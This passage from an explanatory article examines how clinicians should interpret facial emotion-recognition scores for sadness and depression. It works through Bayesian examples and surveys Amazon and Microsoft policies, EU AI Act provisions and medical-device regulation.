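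$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.81}{0.19} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{(1/7)/(6/7)} \approx 1.35$$

Odds of 1.35 to 1 mean a probability of 57 percent. The correction assumes that sad-looking patients resemble the sad faces in the training data, which is doubtful for old or ill patients. A hospital can avoid this assumption by asking several people to label a few hundred of its own recordings and comparing their votes with the scores.

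The label also doesn't identify any facial movement. A mouth corner that droops after a stroke might lead a classifier to return "sad" although the patient has not moved. A FACS coder can determine whether the face moved without any theory of emotion, and Barrett and Keltner could watch the same video and agree that the inner eyebrows rose. They would disagree about what the movement means. Software cannot detect that meaning either, as the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* points out.

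A facial expression is weaker evidence of depression than of sadness. The standard American diagnostic manual requires five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Someone who has lost interest in everything can therefore meet the criteria without feeling sad, and a single frame of video covers only a fraction of a second of those two weeks.

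"Sad" scores and depressive symptoms can be only loosely connected. In *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms*, a study from Hefei, China, Meng, Li and Sun (2026) interviewed 151 people aged 10 to 77 and scored their faces with a seven-class network. A clustering program then divided them into a mostly happy group, a group high in anger, disgust and fear, and a group high in neutrality, sadness and surprise. The angry, disgusted and fearful group reported the most depression on a questionnaire, significantly more than the group high in sadness. A clinic that used high "sad" scores to look for depressive symptoms in this sample would therefore have looked in the wrong group. However, the group high in sadness was also high in neutrality, which could have hidden a link between sadness and depression, and the study excluded anyone with a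 current psychiatric diagnosis.

### From the face to the feeling

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patient feels sad (S) once a clinician has seen the expected face (F):

$$P(S \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(F \mid S)\,P(S) + P(F \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 feel sad. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average across the six emotions that, read as a proportion, is 23 percent. At that rate, 46 of the sad patients make the expected face. Hardly anyone has measured how often people who aren't sad make the same face. If 5 percent of them do, that adds 40 patients. Of the 86 patients with a sad face, 46 are then sad, so the face raises the probability of sadness from 20 percent to about 53 percent. If 10 percent of the others make the face, the probability is only 37 percent. If 23 percent do, the face gives no information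 about whether a patient is sad.

A missing sad face changes little. Of the 914 patients who don't make it, 154 are sad, or about 17 percent.

| Patients who feel sad | Sad face seen, 5% of others make it | Sad face seen, 10% of others make it | Sad face not seen, 5% of others make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 11% | 4% |
| 20% | 53% | 37% | 17% |
| 50% | 82% | 70% | 45% |

The same facial expression is weak evidence of sadness in a general waiting room and fairly strong evidence on a ward where half the patients are sad. Most of the difference comes from the ward's higher rate of sadness, since a clinician there would put the probability at 50 percent before seeing the patient.

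The assumed 5 percent is probably too low for a hospital, because illness, tiredness and poor sleep presumably make some patients look sad whatever they feel.

The calculation also assumes that someone has identified the face correctly, and software makes mistakes. Suppose a program flags 70 percent of the expected sad faces and 5 percent of all other faces, whatever the patient feels. It will then flag about 20 percent of the sad patients and 8.3 percent of the rest, and a flagged patient has a 38 percent chance of being sad. This calculation doesn't use the 0.81 on the screen, and a clinician who reads that score as an 81 percent chance of sadness would overestimate the chance by more than a factor of two.

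The probability of depression is lower still. Suppose 30 percent of the sad patients and 2.5 percent of the others are depressed, so that 80 of the 1,000 patients have depression. If depression affects the face only by making people sad, a correctly identified sad face raises the probability of depression from 8 percent to about 17 percent. These rates are invented, and the assumption about the face favors the software, because depression can also reduce facial expression.

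### Which decisions the score could change

A clinician can act sensibly on a probability well below certainty. If C is the harm of acting when the patient isn't sad and B is the benefit of acting when the patient is, it makes sense to act once the probability exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Asking a patient "How have you been feeling?" takes a minute. If the benefit of noticing a sad patient is 20 times the harm of a needless question, asking is worthwhile when the chance of sadness is above a threshold of 1/21, or about 5 percent. When one patient in five is sad, even a patient without a sad face has a 17 percent chance of being sad, so the clinician should ask everyone, whatever the score. Prescribing an antidepressant requires far more certainty than a face can provide. The score matters only for decisions with a threshold between 17 and 53 percent, or between 17 and 38 percent once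 software errors are included. One such decision is which patients a psychologist with few free appointments should see first.

Emotion scores are still useful within this narrow range. Evidence that raises a probability from 20 to 53 percent compares respectably with many bedside signs. Software can also score every session with the same rule, whereas the five Israeli psychiatrists who watched the same films often disagreed. A camera could record a patient weekly, while a doctor may see her only once a month. Some patients can't describe how they feel, so a clinician has to observe them in some way.

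Emotion scores are best suited to following one patient over time, because the clinician then compares her only with herself. This works only if the recording conditions stay the same. Meng and colleagues recorded each person only once, but their interviews are a fair model. Trained counsellors asked the same questions in the same order, three cameras stood at set heights, participants sat more than 1.5 metres from the interviewer, and panels evened out the light. A clinic would also need to keep the same software version and the same interviewer, since facial expressions in the psychosis-risk study varied with who was asking the questions.

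Some variation would remain. Suppose a patient's average "sad" score has a standard deviation of 0.10 between recordings when nothing about her has changed. The difference between two recordings then exceeds

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.10 \approx 0.28$$

only 5 percent of the time. A fall from 0.81 to 0.60 is within that range and may mean nothing. With three recordings before treatment and three after it, the limit drops to 0.16, and the same fall would be worth noticing. It would still be a change in how her face looks. She may feel better, or she may have started a drug that stiffens facial muscles, had a dental injection, or got used to the camera.

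Comparing groups is also defensible, because random errors cancel out across many people. A trial with about 175 patients in each arm has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the average scores. But with that difference, a randomly chosen patient from the higher-scoring arm would score higher than one from the other arm only about 58 percent of the time. Errors that affect a whole group don't cancel. If the drug in one arm reduces facial movement, every patient taking it looks more neutral, and a larger trial only makes the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

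In both uses, the researcher can treat the score as a measure of behaviour. Meng and colleagues do this when they describe habitual expressions as "behavioural phenotypes" and not as direct signs of what someone feels. The predictors in their final model of mental health risk are personality traits from a questionnaire, chiefly neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion.

### Neutral scores and labels in the record

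The most likely harm is that someone reads "neutral" as "not distressed". In the example of 1,000 patients, 154 of the 200 sad patients never make the expected face. A nurse who skipped the question for everyone without a sad score would miss more than three-quarters of the sad patients, and software errors would hardly change that total. The nurse would be most likely to miss patients with Parkinson's disease or blunted affect.

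A false "sad" can do harm too, particularly after it enters the medical record. A clinician sees the score and writes "appears sad". A colleague reads the note a week later, sees the same score in the file, and treats the two as separate observations. Bayes' rule shows how much difference that makes. In odds, a 20 percent chance is 0.25 to 1, and the face multiplies it by 0.23/0.05, or 4.6:

$$0.25 \times 4.6 = 1.15 \ (53\%), \qquad 0.25 \times 4.6 \times 4.6 = 5.29 \ (84\%)$$

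If one sign justifies a probability of 53 percent, and a second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 84 percent, then counting the first sign twice also gives 84 percent, though only 53 is justified. A reader could not detect this mistake from the file. Consecutive video frames cause the same problem, because a face that looks sad in one frame will look sad in the next.

An emotion label in a patient's record is also less specific than it looks. Larsen and colleagues found that recorded utterances with the same label varied considerably in valence, arousal and dominance. One patient labelled "sad" may be agitated and another barely able to speak, a difference a psychiatrist would want to know about.

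### What Amazon and Microsoft tell their customers

Amazon sells emotion recognition as part of Rekognition, its image analysis service. On the *Emotion* page of its developer documentation, Amazon states that the output "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and that customers should not use it as one. Its example is a person who pretends to have a sad face but may not be sad. So Amazon rejects the third claim in the table. But this page is for the programmers who connect Rekognition to a hospital's software, and the clinician may see only "SAD" and a confidence of 81.

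In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service, immediately for new customers and by 30 June 2023 for existing ones. Its reasons included privacy, the lack of agreement on what emotions are, and the fact that the link between facial expression and emotion does not generalise across uses, regions and groups of people. It withdrew smile detection and estimates of gender and age at the same time.

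Despite the withdrawal, Microsoft kept the features for accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. According to the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, the retirement applied only to the Azure Face services, and Microsoft promised no more than careful analysis of other emotion systems.

### The EU AI Act

European legislators had similar doubts. Recital 44 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles, refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, all of which Barrett and colleagues assessed in their 2019 review.

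The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* gives happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement as examples. Fear is missing, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* confirms that the list isn't exhaustive. Pain and fatigue are outside the definition because they count as physical states under the Act. Detecting a frown or a smile is also outside it, unless someone uses the expression to infer an emotion.

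EU law separates some of the claims that a score such as "sad, 0.81" combines. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. Software that reports sadness would therefore fall within the definition, while software that reports only raised inner eyebrows would not.

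Whether detecting depression counts as emotion recognition is less clear. The guidelines state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but they also list detecting depression among its medical uses. A tool that infers sadness in order to classify a person as depressed would presumably count, but one that looks for depression in written messages would not, because text is not biometric data.

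Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, such as therapeutic use (Recital 44). The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants, but its guidelines allow a call centre to track its customers' anger, though not its staff's. By the same reasoning, the ban should not cover a patient's face in a clinic, but it would cover the nurse's face in the same video unless the system had a medical or safety purpose. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices*, so courts could disagree.

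Emotion recognition systems not covered by the ban count as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, control data quality, document the system and allow for human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban in workplaces and educational institutions |
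| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The postponement of the high-risk requirements did not change the ban or the duty to inform people, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A hospital that scores patients' emotions today must therefore tell them, but it can't yet count on the maker having met those requirements.

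If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An emotion classifier launched in 2026 could therefore be sold to private clinics for years without meeting those duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

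### Medical-device rules

The AI Act's duties will apply to medical devices in addition to the rules for such devices, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. In Europe, the PainChek app is subject to the medical device rules but not to the Act's rules on emotion recognition, because the Act does not count pain as an emotion.

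In the United States, the FDA (2025) authorised PainChek Adult in October 2025 and put it in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The authorisation covers only non-verbal patients with moderate to severe dementia who live in nursing homes, so it would not extend to hospital wards like those in the London study. Only trained staff may use the app, on prescription and as an aid alongside other assessment, never as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. The FDA identified two main dangers, a falsely high score that leads to inappropriate treatment and a falsely low one that leaves pain untreated. It noted that either could come from the software or from someone misreading a correct result.

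The agency also set conditions for similar products. The maker must test the software on the intended patients against a clinical reference standard, check that repeated assessments agree, and show that users can interpret the output from the instructions alone. A general emotion classifier with a developer's disclaimer meets none of these conditions, and it doesn't have to if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

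In Britain, software also counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. A "mood insight" app sold without medical claims may therefore fall outside the rules even if a clinician uses it on patients, but the same app would be covered if the company sold it to screen for depression. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the rules but does not approve each product. Makers of the lowest-risk devices declare that they comply and register with the agency, while independent bodies assess higher-risk devices.

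### What a report should state

The FDA's labelling rules for pain software are a good starting point for emotion scores. The maker must describe the patients in the training data and the results of clinical testing, name the groups for whom the software may not work, and explain the risks of misreading the output. A report about a patient needs the same information in brief, plus details of the recording.

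Readers should check the label set first, because it determines which answers were possible. Rekognition's list has eight states, including "calm" and "confused", plus "unknown", but no "neutral". It might label a patient with blunted affect "calm", which sounds more reassuring than "neutral".

The report should identify the annotators and what they judged. Ten crowd workers judging web photographs and patients rating their own sadness measure different things, even if both produce the label "sad". The population matters too, so the report should say if nobody has tested the software on people with the patient's condition.

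A report should convey the uncertainty by giving all the class scores and explaining what they estimate, since "0.81" can be read in several ways. It should also state how the frame was selected. A ten-minute video at 25 frames a second has 15,000 frames. If the software wrongly gave a high "sad" score to one frame in a thousand, it would label about 15 frames sad in an interview of that length, and a report that showed only the highest-scoring frame would make almost every patient look sad.

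Above all, the report needs the patient's own account, recorded separately from the score. PainChek tells its users to ask for a pain rating from anyone who can give one, and to use the facial analysis for those who can't reliably put their pain into words. The same order makes sense for sadness. An entry for one patient might read:

> The patient was interviewed for twelve minutes with the usual room, camera and interviewer. The model scores seven classes, six emotions and neutral. It was trained on web photographs, each labelled by ten crowd workers, and has not been tested on psychiatric patients. Its average scores were .52 for neutral, .34 for sad and .14 for the other five classes together. The highest sad score in any frame was .81, and 9% of frames could not be scored. The patient says she is not sad but has slept four hours a night since Sunday.
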